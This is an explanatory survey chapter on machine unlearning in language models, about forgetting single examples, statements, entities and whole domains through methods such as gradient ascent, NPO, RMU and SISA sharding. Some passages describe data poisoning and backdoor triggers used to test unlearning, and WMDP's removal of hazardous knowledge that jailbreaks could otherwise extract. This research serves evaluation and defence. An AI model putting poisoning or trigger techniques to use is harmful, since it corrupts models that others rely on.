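# The granularity of unlearning targets: single examples, statements, entities and fields of knowledge

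## What is to be forgotten: one example, one statement, one entity or one field

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its developers train it on a huge body of writing, most of it from the web, by adjusting its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) until it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The model memorizes some passages almost verbatim, but it retains far more as knowledge, and can answer questions about a person, a novel or a branch of chemistry in words that appear nowhere in its training data. Here, a model knows a fact if it gives true statements of it a higher probability than false ones. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove some of the memorized text or knowledge after training while leaving the rest unchanged.

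Privacy law first motivated work on unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent, but a model may still answer questions about someone long after the web page about them has gone. Copyright holders have a related complaint, and *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites the lawsuit in which the New York Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of training on its articles. Safety became a motive later. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. They reason that a model without this knowledge cannot reveal it, even if a user tricks the model into answering.

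Unlearning requests vary widely in scope. One person may want her contact details removed but her professional achievements kept, a case that Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) consider common in practice in *FAME*. Another may want everything about her removed from the model. A publisher may want one text removed, while a biosecurity team may want to remove much of virology. The target can be the influence of a single training record, a single statement, everything about one person or thing, or a whole field, and a method that works for one of these may well fail for another.

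### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference

Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $D_f$ is the data given to the unlearning algorithm to specify what the model should forget. The retain set $D_r$ is the data the algorithm uses to preserve everything else the model has learned. In the textbook case, $D_f$ is a subset of $D$ and $D_r$ is the rest of $D$.

In the textbook case, the standard of comparison is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $D_f$. Unlearning is exact if it yields a model with the same distribution as the retrained reference. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of examples), so two runs on the same data give different models. Retraining meets this standard trivially. Sharded retraining, which splits the data in advance so that only part of the training needs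 repeating, also meets it. Approximate unlearning requires only a model that behaves much as the retrained reference would. Nearly all work on unlearning in large language models is approximate, since retraining one can cost millions of dollars and take weeks of computation.

A reference model retrained without the target data still answers questions about it. Savelli and colleagues trained small models on the lives of invented actors and asked when one of them, Monica Hughes, was born. The correct answer was 21 March 1987. The model that had not been trained on her life gave the date as 26 July 1984, in the same wording as the correct answer. A model trained to refuse replied that it was not well versed in the subject, which Savelli and colleagues regard as a telltale sign that it had been trained on her life. Judged against the retrained reference, a confident wrong answer can therefore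 count as a success and an honest-sounding refusal as a failure.

For commercial models, the reference is mostly hypothetical. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scale of the data rules out full retraining and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary corpora. Researchers who want a reference therefore build a small one. They fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on new material, fine-tune a second copy on the same material without the forget set, and compare the two.

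Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish the forget set from the target set, which is everything that should be gone after unlearning, whether or not the forget set contains it. They drew the distinction for people and characters, but it applies to any unlearning request. It is easy to miss in the textbook case, where the two sets are the same.

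### The common objective and five methods

Most methods fine-tune the model to minimise a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that training pushes down. In the form that Ren and colleagues give, it is

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The forget loss $L_f$, computed on the forget set, falls as the model loses its grip on that material. The retain loss $L_r$, computed on the retain set, rises when the model deteriorates or drifts there. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting one is willing to trade for how much stability.

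In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text $y$ after a prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the model before unlearning, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a data set.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent flips the sign on the forget set and minimises

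$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

with no retain loss at all. The hope is that pushing the probability of the forget texts down will undo the training that pushed it up. The trouble is that the logarithm has no floor: as the probability nears zero, the loss heads for minus infinity. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, worked through a toy classifier and found that the gradient keeps a constant size even on an example that the classifier has already stopped predicting, so that every further step can move it by as much again. In their experiments with language models the result was what they call catastrophic collapse. The model's usefulness fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish.

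Gradient difference adds the missing retain loss, which is just ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Training raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering its loss on the retain set. A common variant replaces the retain-set loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set have moved from those of the original model. In both versions, the loss on the forget set can still rise without limit.

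Negative preference optimization, or NPO, deals with the floor. It descends from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Zhang and colleagues treat each forget text as the rejected answer and drop the preferred one, which leaves

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

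with $\beta$ a positive constant. The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets, and because of the added 1 inside the logarithm the loss can never drop below zero. Differentiating shows what this buys. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, a weight that equals 1 at the outset. With $\beta = 1$, a text at a tenth of its original probability gets a push of less than a fifth of the initial strength, and one at a hundredth gets about a fiftieth. So NPO eases off text by text. As $\beta$ approaches zero the easing disappears and the method turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent; they got their best results with a retain loss added.

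Training to refuse goes about it differently and gives the model something to say instead:

$$L_{\text{refuse}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question from the forget set and $\tilde{y}$ is a reply such as "I do not know the answer". Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used 100 versions of that reply in *TOFU*. They call the method preference optimization, which is confusing because they found the actual DPO objective unstable and used ordinary training on the new replies instead. Neither term in the formula diverges, but neither acts directly on the old answer, so its probability falls only as far as the refusal displaces it. Other papers do use DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

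Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from the WMDP project of Li and colleagues, leaves the output alone and works on the inside of the network. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long vector of numbers, $h^{(l)}(x)$ at layer $l$. RMU minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\| h_\theta^{(l)}(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\| h_\theta^{(l)}(x) - h_{\text{ref}}^{(l)}(x) \right\|^2$$

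where $u$ is a random direction, fixed at the start, and $c$ sets how far to push along it. The first term drives the internal representation of every forget text towards the same meaningless point, so that the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, pins the representation of retain texts to where the original model had it. RMU needs no questions and answers, only running text, which suits a forget set made of scientific papers. The choice of $c$ is delicate because representations grow longer in deeper layers; *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, AdapRMU, that sets it from the length of the forget representation. In an early version of the WMDP paper the method had another name, CUT, and a more elaborate direction. Li and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "You are a novice at" and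 "You are an expert at" some dangerous subject, and used the difference between the two internal representations.

None of these five formulas includes the target set. Each averages over $D_f$ and $D_r$, and the same code runs whether $D_f$ holds one paragraph or ten thousand articles. Researchers account for the level of the request when they choose the data and when they decide what to test afterwards.

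### Four levels, from a page to a universe

The Harry Potter novels have served as a test case since *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), an early attempt at approximate unlearning in a language model. After unlearning, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". The novels also provide targets at every level, from a single example to a field of knowledge.

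Suppose a training corpus contains one page of one of the books, and someone wants that record removed. This is an example-level request, which targets the influence of particular training records, here the difference the page made to the weights. Anyone with access to the corpus can specify the target completely by giving the record. The retrained reference is also well defined, as a model trained on the same corpus without that page. But this reference would still contain almost all the information on the page, learned from the pages before and after, other copies, reviews and fan sites. An algorithm can therefore succeed completely at the example level and leave a model that can still retell the scene.

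A request may instead concern a statement, such as that Ron Weasley is 16. The example comes from *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents BiForget, a system that generates forget sets. At the statement level, the target is a fact, a claim or a text in whatever record or wording it occurs. Xu and colleagues define a "real" forget set, which contains the training texts that match the statement, and an "ideal" one, which adds every equivalent text, including paraphrases and logical entailments, whether or not it occurs in the corpus. The ideal set would include "Ron comes of age next year", which conveys his age to a reader who knows that wizards come of age at 17. Xu and colleagues describe such targets as enumerable, which is true of the facts but not of the unlimited number of sentences that can convey them. To build a retrained reference for the statement,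 one would have to find and delete every such sentence in the corpus. Xu and colleagues instead delete only the verbatim matches, which they consider the most feasible standard.

At the entity level, the target is everything the model has learned about Ron, such as his age, his brothers, his fear of spiders and how he speaks. Ma and colleagues call an entity's knowledge an abstract set that nobody can define in advance. They conclude that entity-level unlearning needs a step that the lower levels can skip, the construction of a forget set, which they do by questioning the model about the entity and keeping the answers it confirms. The borders of an entity are also unclear. Ron's friendship with Harry is a fact about both of them, so whoever deletes Ron has to decide how much knowledge about Harry can be lost too. Qiu and colleagues cite these ties between entities as one reason they consider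 the task significantly harder than deleting given texts.

The whole Harry Potter universe is a domain-level target, a body of knowledge that includes all its people, places, rules and events. Xu and colleagues define such a target through a function that assigns every text to a domain, so the real forget set is every text assigned to "Harry Potter". No list of examples settles in advance how to classify borderline texts, such as a news story about the film studios or an essay on boarding-school fiction. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a similar point when it distinguishes the Harry Potter books, which can be handed over as a forget set, from the concept of Harry Potter, which a generative model does not hold in any single place. Researchers working on domain-level targets accept that their forget set is a sample. Li and colleagues used papers from the medical database PubMed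 for biosecurity and crawled the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. They deliberately kept their exam questions away from the algorithm because they wanted a method that could remove a whole distribution of knowledge from limited samples.

So a complete list of the target exists for a record, exists for a statement only if one ignores its different wordings, and does not exist for a character or a universe. At every level, the knowledge to be retained is even harder to list, because it is everything else the model knows. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) calls this an asymmetric generalization problem: forgetting has to spread only to other phrasings and indirect questions, while retention has to spread from a small retain set to every unrelated fact. If forgetting spreads too little, the target resurfaces (under-forgetting), and if it spreads too far, the model also loses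 neighbouring knowledge (over-forgetting).

### TOFU, and a quarrel over labels

Much of the evidence at the lower levels comes from one benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). It consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. A typical question asks in which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes (historical fiction). Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the pairs, but fixed each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' professions beforehand, because a trial run with a bare prompt had produced authors born mostly in the 1970s, very often in August, whose book titles were full of words like "echoes", "whispers", "shadows" and "tides".

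Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, after which it answers most of the questions correctly. The task is then to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs), using computation that grows no faster than the forget set. The remaining authors form the retain set, and researchers use questions about real authors and general world knowledge to measure how far any damage spreads. Because the authors appear nowhere else, the researchers know exactly where the model got its information. The material is also small enough that they can fine-tune the same base model without the forgotten authors and use it as a reference. The setting mimics the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article.

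Which level is this? The literature does not agree, and neither does it agree about Harry Potter.

| Work | Terms it uses | Where TOFU goes | Where Harry Potter goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | entity level; instance level (the answer to one question about a person) | entity | not classified |
| Ma and colleagues | entity-level; instance-level (specific facts defined in advance) | data for entity-level tests | entity |
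| Savelli and colleagues | entity-level; instance-level (some facts about a person go, others stay) | entity | not classified |
| Qiu and colleagues | sample-level (given text sequences); entity-level (people and books, but also biases and capabilities) | not classified | sample, as a copyright case |
| Xu and colleagues | domain-level; instance-level (specific statements or passages) | instance | domain |

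The sharpest disagreement is about TOFU. Xu and colleagues say that they base their instance-level definition on TOFU's own description. But Maini and colleagues write that all their settings target entities, and they mention instance-level forgetting only to leave it for future work. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) agrees with them and credits TOFU with introducing the entity-level setting. BiForget's instance-level label is wrong given the benchmark's stated aim.

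Everything the model learned about Carmen Montenegro is in 20 question-answer pairs, and the standard test gives all 20 to the algorithm. Her target set is therefore a finite list of statements, identical to both the forget set and a set of training records. An algorithm that erases those pairs meets an example-level, a statement-level and an entity-level request at once, at least as far as the wording of the pairs goes, which no one could do for Ron Weasley. Ma and colleagues used the same data to create a much more realistic entity-level problem. They kept the 20 pairs as the target set, gave the algorithm a different 20 pairs that they had extracted from the model itself, and checked how much of the original set remained.

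"Instance-level" is the least consistently used of these terms. In one paper it means a single answer about a person, in another a statement or a passage, and in a third any fact specified in advance. "Entity" is not much more consistent, since it can cover a novelist, a novel or a social bias. A result reported under either label is hard to interpret without knowing what was supposed to be forgotten and how much of it the algorithm was given.

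## Deleting the influence of single training examples

The right to erasure in Article 17 applies to personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People can invoke it when they withdraw consent, or when an organisation no longer needs their data or has processed them unlawfully. Ren and colleagues point out that an organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable technical steps to tell others processing the data about the request. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so it does not entitle politicians to have every article about them removed from a newspaper's archive.

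A person's right to erasure covers information about them wherever it appears, but a single training record may contain only some of that information, mixed with information about other people. For example, a local news report on a car accident might name two drivers, a witness and a police officer. If one driver obtains erasure, deleting the whole report also removes the information about the other three people and the accident, which she never asked for. Information about her remains in the follow-up story, the court listing and every copy of the report on other sites.

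In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, using any means they might reasonably use. For cases where a developer processed data unlawfully, the Board lists possible orders ranging from erasing part of the dataset to erasing the model.

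The Board's criterion for anonymity concerns what people can extract from a model, while the formal theory of example-level unlearning concerns what the model was trained on, so a model can satisfy either one without the other. A model that was never trained on the accident report may still output the driver's name because it was trained on the follow-up. Another model may have been trained on the report but retained nothing that anyone could extract.

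### The formal target

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe a service provider whose users may each withdraw their data, whether that means one record or many. Write $A$ for the training algorithm and $U$ for the unlearning algorithm. In these terms, exact unlearning requires that, for every set $W$ of possible models,

$$\Pr\left[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in W\right] = \Pr\left[A(D \setminus D_f) \in W\right]$$

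The set $W$ could contain, for instance, all models that complete a certain prompt with the driver's address. For any choice of $W$, the unlearned model must be exactly as likely to be in $W$ as the retrained reference.

Bourtoule and colleagues observe that two training runs on different data can end with the same weights, so nobody can verify this equation by inspecting one finished model. The evidence has to come from the procedure. They suggest that a provider could publish its code and let a supervisory authority audit it.

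The usual relaxation tolerates a small mismatch between the two distributions:

$$\Pr\left[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in W\right] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr\left[A(D \setminus D_f) \in W\right] + \delta$$

and the same inequality has to hold with the two probabilities swapped. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between them: at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, unlearning can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely than retraining would. The parameter $\delta$ is a small additional allowance for events that break the ratio. Setting both to zero restores the exact definition.

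### Sharded retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues meet the exact standard with a scheme called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). Before training begins, they limit how much of the model any record can affect.

The provider shuffles the $N$ training records, splits them into $S$ disjoint shards, and trains a separate model on each shard without sharing gradients between models. It also divides each shard into $R$ slices. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves the weights, then continues training on the first two slices and saves the weights again, and so on until it has trained on the whole shard. To answer a query, the provider runs all $S$ models and takes a majority vote.

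When someone asks for a deletion, the provider looks up the record's shard and slice, loads the weights it saved just before adding that slice, and repeats training from that point without the record. The other $S - 1$ models were not trained on the record, so they stay the same. The voting rule must not depend on the training data, or it would need unlearning too. Bourtoule and colleagues tried a controller that learned how much weight to give each model, but its gains were too modest to justify the extra unlearning.

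With 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining one model in 20. Slicing saves less, because a record in an early slice affects all the training that follows. With $R$ slices, the provider repeats on average a fraction $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$ of the shard's training, so even an unlimited number of slices speeds up a typical deletion by only a factor of 1.5. Slicing also requires disk space for the saved weights.

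Deleting several records at once requires much more retraining than deleting one. If a person appears in $m$ records scattered at random over 20 shards, a given shard contains none of them with probability $0.95^m$, so the expected number of shards to retrain is $20 \times (1 - 0.95^m)$.

| Records about the person | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the model parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
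| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Deleting a hundred mentions therefore takes almost as much computation as retraining from scratch. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding disappears at around three requests per shard. This is because, with $S$ shards, the share left untouched after $3S$ random deletions is $(1 - 1/S)^{3S}$, which is close to $e^{-3}$, or 5%, when $S$ is reasonably large.

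Their experiments, all on classifiers, show the same decline. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases, 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs, and 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The shard formula gives factors of about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 for sharding alone, so slicing presumably accounts for the rest.

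Using more shards would reduce the amount of retraining. With 1,000 shards, a hundred scattered records would fall in only about 95 of them, or under 10%. But each model would then learn from a thousandth of the data. Even on simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues lost more than 5 percentage points of accuracy when they used more than 20 shards. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, where each model saw few examples of each class. The share of photographs with the correct label among the model's top five guesses fell by 16 percentage points on average.

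They recovered most of the accuracy on one difficult task by starting every shard from a model already trained on public data. Most versions of SISA for language models use the same idea. Qiu and colleagues report that these methods mainly cover the further training of an existing base model, and that some of them freeze the base and train only small added components on each shard. This makes storage and retraining practical, but the guarantee does not cover the base model, which is normally the part that would have been trained on a web page about the driver. SISA also has to be set up before training, so it cannot be used on a model that has already been trained without it.

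### Grouping records by person

Putting all of a person's records in the same shard avoids the problem of scattered records, because deleting a hundred of them then takes no more retraining than deleting one. Bourtoule and colleagues assume that each user's data lie in a single shard, since this saves the most time. They also tested placing the users most likely to request deletion together in small shards. In a simulation with three countries whose residents had different propensities to ask, this reduced the expected amount of retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that it could also make predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be especially likely to withdraw their data.

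Grouping training data by person works for a shop or a hospital, where every record has an account number, but web text has no such identifier. If a developer files an accident report that involves four people under one driver, it is in the wrong shard for the other three. Filing it under all four means merging their groups, and because each of them appears in other reports with other people, the merging continues until most of the web is in one shard. Copying the report into four shards avoids the merging, but then one deletion request affects all four shards. Developers would also have to recognise people whom a page describes without naming, and tell apart those who share a name.

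### Guarantees for one record and for a hundred

Differential privacy can prepare a model for deletion requests without splitting it. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. The model is then already close to one trained without the record, so the provider can leave it unchanged when a deletion request arrives. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) formalizes this as a removal step that returns the same model.

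Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of unlearning because it only keeps a record's influence small, while they take deletion to require that the record have no influence at all. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to zero would remove the influence, but then the model could not learn anything from anyone's data. Their objection rules out differential privacy under the exact definition of unlearning, but not under the relaxed one, which allows a small difference. The GDPR does not specify a value of $\varepsilon$ that would count as erasure.

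The more serious problem for a person with many records is that the guarantee weakens with each of them. Take pure differential privacy, where $\delta = 0$, and remove $k$ records one after another. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so all $k$ together can change it by

$$\Pr\left[A(D) \in W\right] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr\left[A(D \setminus D_f) \in W\right], \qquad |D_f| = k$$

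With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, about 1.1. For 100 records the bound is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the retrained reference could be almost certain under the current model. The actual influence of the 100 records may be far smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out this worst case.

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model with differential privacy from the start. At each step, the algorithm caps the gradient of every training example to limit its influence on the weights, then adds random noise. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team made these sequences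 by splitting long documents and packing short ones together, so a protected unit can be a fragment of a novel or several unrelated web pages.

Some documents appear in the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy of a sequence counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. For seven sequences, the factor rises from $e^2$, about 7, to $e^{14}$, about 1.2 million. The additive term also grows, to $\delta(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon})$ for $k$ sequences. At VaultGemma's limits on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this term passes 1 at 13 sequences. Since no probability exceeds 1, the general group bound guarantees nothing for 13 or more sequences, although an analysis specific to the algorithm might give a tighter bound.

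In a post announcing *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply it if many sequences contain information about it. They add that protecting each user would be better where developers can clearly map data to users, which they cannot do for a web corpus.

The protection seems to work at the level of single training examples. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact reproductions and none within an edit distance of 10%, while every earlier Gemma model had produced some. But the model is weak on facts, scoring 11.2 on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, against 39.8 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe,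 so privacy does not account for the whole gap.

### How many deletions a model can absorb

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) examines how many records a provider can delete before the model becomes too inaccurate. It defines deletion capacity as the largest number of records that a pair of learning and unlearning algorithms can forget, at given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, while the expected error on new data stays within a fixed margin $\gamma$ of the best achievable.

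For $n$ training records in $d$ dimensions, differentially private training in general guarantees a deletion capacity of only the order of $n/d^{1/2}$. Sekhari and colleagues constructed an unlearning algorithm that reaches the order of $n/d^{1/4}$. With 10,000 dimensions, and leaving constants aside, the first figure is a hundredth of the data and the second a tenth. The unlearning algorithm has the higher capacity because it is given the records to remove and can correct for those in particular. Differentially private training has to hide every record before anyone has asked for a deletion, and preparing for $m$ deletions requires a smaller $\varepsilon$ for each. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later determined the exact limits of the approach through differential privacy.

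The larger capacity holds for convex losses, which have no local minima besides the global one. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the theorem doesn't give a capacity for language models, but it does show that a provider gains something by designing for deletion instead of relying on privacy alone.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies algorithms that receive only the trained model and the records to forget. It shows that different datasets can produce the same model yet require very different models after the same deletion. For example, the numbers 1, 5, 9 and the numbers 4, 5, 9 both have the median 5, but after deleting the 9, the median is 3 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. An algorithm that receives only the 5 and the 9 can't determine which answer is correct. A model that has to support arbitrary deletions may therefore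 need to memorize more about its training data than ordinary training requires.

This is an awkward result for a technique meant to protect privacy, and one response is to weaken the standard. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) argues that the comparison with full retraining is too strict because it protects against an attacker who might hold all the remaining data. The paper proposes protecting only against someone who gains access to what the system has stored, so a provider that stores less has less to remove. Its exact algorithm covers linear classification, with a generalization to other classifiers, but does not yet extend to language models.

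### Records that shaped the training set

All these definitions start from a finished training set $D$, but developers filter their raw data first, for example by discarding near-duplicates. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) shows that a record can affect the model even if the filter discarded it.

Their smallest example has three records, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in that order. Record $b$ resembles $a$, and $c$ resembles $b$, but $c$ does not resemble $a$. The filter discards any record that resembles an earlier one in the raw collection, even if it has discarded that earlier one too. It therefore discards $b$ because of $a$ and $c$ because of $b$, and the model trains on $a$ alone. If the person who wrote $b$ then asks for its deletion, a SISA provider would find it in no shard and retrain nothing, since $b$ was never in the training set. But if the provider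 ran the filter again without $b$, the filter would keep $c$, and the model would train on $a$ and $c$.

Let $C$ be the filter and let $D$ now stand for the raw collection. A provider that only updates its old training set computes $A(C(D) \setminus D_f)$, while a fresh start would give $A(C(D \setminus D_f))$. Jayraj and colleagues argue for the second as the target. To reach it, the provider has to keep some of the records it rejected. How many depends on its deletion budget, the total number of deletions it promises to support. A rejected record with four earlier look-alikes can enter the training set only after all four have been deleted, so a provider that has promised at most three more deletions can safely discard that record's content.

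A small increase in the deletion budget can sharply increase how much the provider has to store. Jayraj and colleagues construct a family of datasets for which the provider needs to keep no private information at one budget, but every private feature of the rejected candidates if the budget allows one more deletion. The current model is identical in both cases, so inspecting it doesn't reveal how much the provider has to store.

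A test on real data used 1,001 questions from the forum AskUbuntu and varied how similar two questions had to be before the filter discarded the later one. At 13 of the 51 cutoffs, from 0.84 to 0.96, at least one rejected question let another in when deleted. At 0.90, the filter rejected 497 questions, and deleting any one of 50 of these let another in. The repair algorithm recovered the correct training set in all 13,056 checks.

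A developer would probably not choose those cutoffs for removing duplicates. Jayraj and colleagues asked two language models to judge whether pairs above each cutoff had the same meaning, and would continue only if 95% of pairs did. The highest rate was 40%, at cutoffs of 0.99 and 0.995, where no deletion let another question in. At 0.90 the rate was 0.01%, and they cancelled the planned study of a practical task because no cutoff met the requirement. Their exact repair of a model, as opposed to its training set, covers only ridge regression, a simple linear method. The three-record example refutes the assumption that rejected data can never matter, but how often such data matter in training a language model remains unknown.

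### A test for traces of a single record

Approximate methods such as gradient ascent come without a proof that they remove a record's influence, so researchers have to test whether they do. Many use membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, object that such tests measure only how the model responds to the deleted record itself, although a record can also change how the model responds to other inputs. They therefore base their test on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a small part of the training data to change the model's behaviour.

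Their Gaussian poison does no visible damage and works like a dye. The tester takes clean training records, adds random noise $\xi_i$ to each record $i$, and keeps a copy of the noise. The developer trains on the altered records, then unlearns them. For each record, the tester now computes the gradient $g_i$, the direction in which a small change to the clean input would raise the model's loss fastest, and correlates it with the noise. In a normalized form, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the statistic is

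$$T_i = \frac{\langle \xi_i, g_i \rangle}{\sigma \lVert g_i \rVert}$$

If the model was not trained on the noise, the gradient $g_i$ cannot depend on it, and $T_i$ follows a standard normal distribution. If training on the noisy record had a lasting effect on the model, the gradient partly aligns with the noise and the mean of $T_i$ moves away from zero. This shift may be too small to detect from one record, but averaging over 400 records reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, which makes a small shift detectable. Text consists of discrete tokens, so for a language model the noise has to be added to the vectors that represent them.

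The test has two advantages over comparing answers. It needs no retrained model as a reference, because the mathematics determines how the statistic would behave for such a model. It also separates the influence of a single record from what the model would have known anyway. A model can learn the driver's name from a dozen pages, but the noise $\xi_i$ occurs only in record $i$, so any trace of it must come from that record.

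Pawelczyk and colleagues applied this test, together with poisons that cause targeted or general errors, to seven unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave every method the complete list of poisoned records as its forget set. None could undo all the types of poison, even with a relatively large amount of computing power. The test can be used to evaluate a method, but the driver cannot use it to check whether a provider has deleted her page, because the noise has to be planted before training.

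### What remains after a perfect deletion

Exact deletion can leave poison in a model when the list of poisoned records is incomplete. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) studies image classifiers trained on some pictures that contain a trigger, a pattern an attacker adds so that the model misbehaves whenever it sees it. The developer has identified only some of the poisoned pictures. Retraining from scratch without them deletes their influence exactly, but it removed only 40.68% of the poison because the new model learned the same trigger from the poisoned pictures that remained. The paper's own method, designed to work from a partial list, removed 93.72%.

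The retrained classifier perfectly met the formal target of example-level unlearning and Schoepf's did not, but Schoepf's did better at disabling the trigger. The attacker's trigger appeared in many training examples, and exact unlearning requires the model to keep whatever it can learn from those outside the forget set. Information about the driver in the accident report similarly appears in the follow-up, the court listing and the copies, and neither she nor the developer has a complete list of these documents.

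## Removing a statement or a text wherever it occurs

The driver in the accident report wants the model to stop connecting her with the accident, and she probably doesn't care which web page it learned about her from. This is a statement-level request. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting her lyrics makes a similar request, but in her case the exact words matter.

Someone who asks for a statement or a text to be removed wherever it occurs cannot give the developer a finished forget set. The developer has to build one from the request, and may miss copies of the text, other wordings of the statement, or other facts that would let someone infer it.

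Let $s$ be the statement, $D$ the training corpus, and let $x' \sim x$ mean that two texts carry the same information. In these symbols, the real and ideal forget sets of Xu and colleagues are

$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in D : x = s\}, \qquad D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin D : x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in D_f^{\text{real}}\}$$

They write out the second formula for domains and carry it over to statements by analogy, but the analogy does not quite hold. If the corpus contains both "Ron is 16 years old" and "Ron, aged 16", the paraphrase belongs to neither set, because it is not a verbatim match and it does occur in $D$. If the corpus contains only the paraphrase, both sets are empty, although a model could easily have learned Ron's age from it. Their description in words makes the intention clear, and a simpler definition would capture it by including every text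 $x$ with $x \sim s$, inside the corpus or outside it.

### Finding every copy of a song

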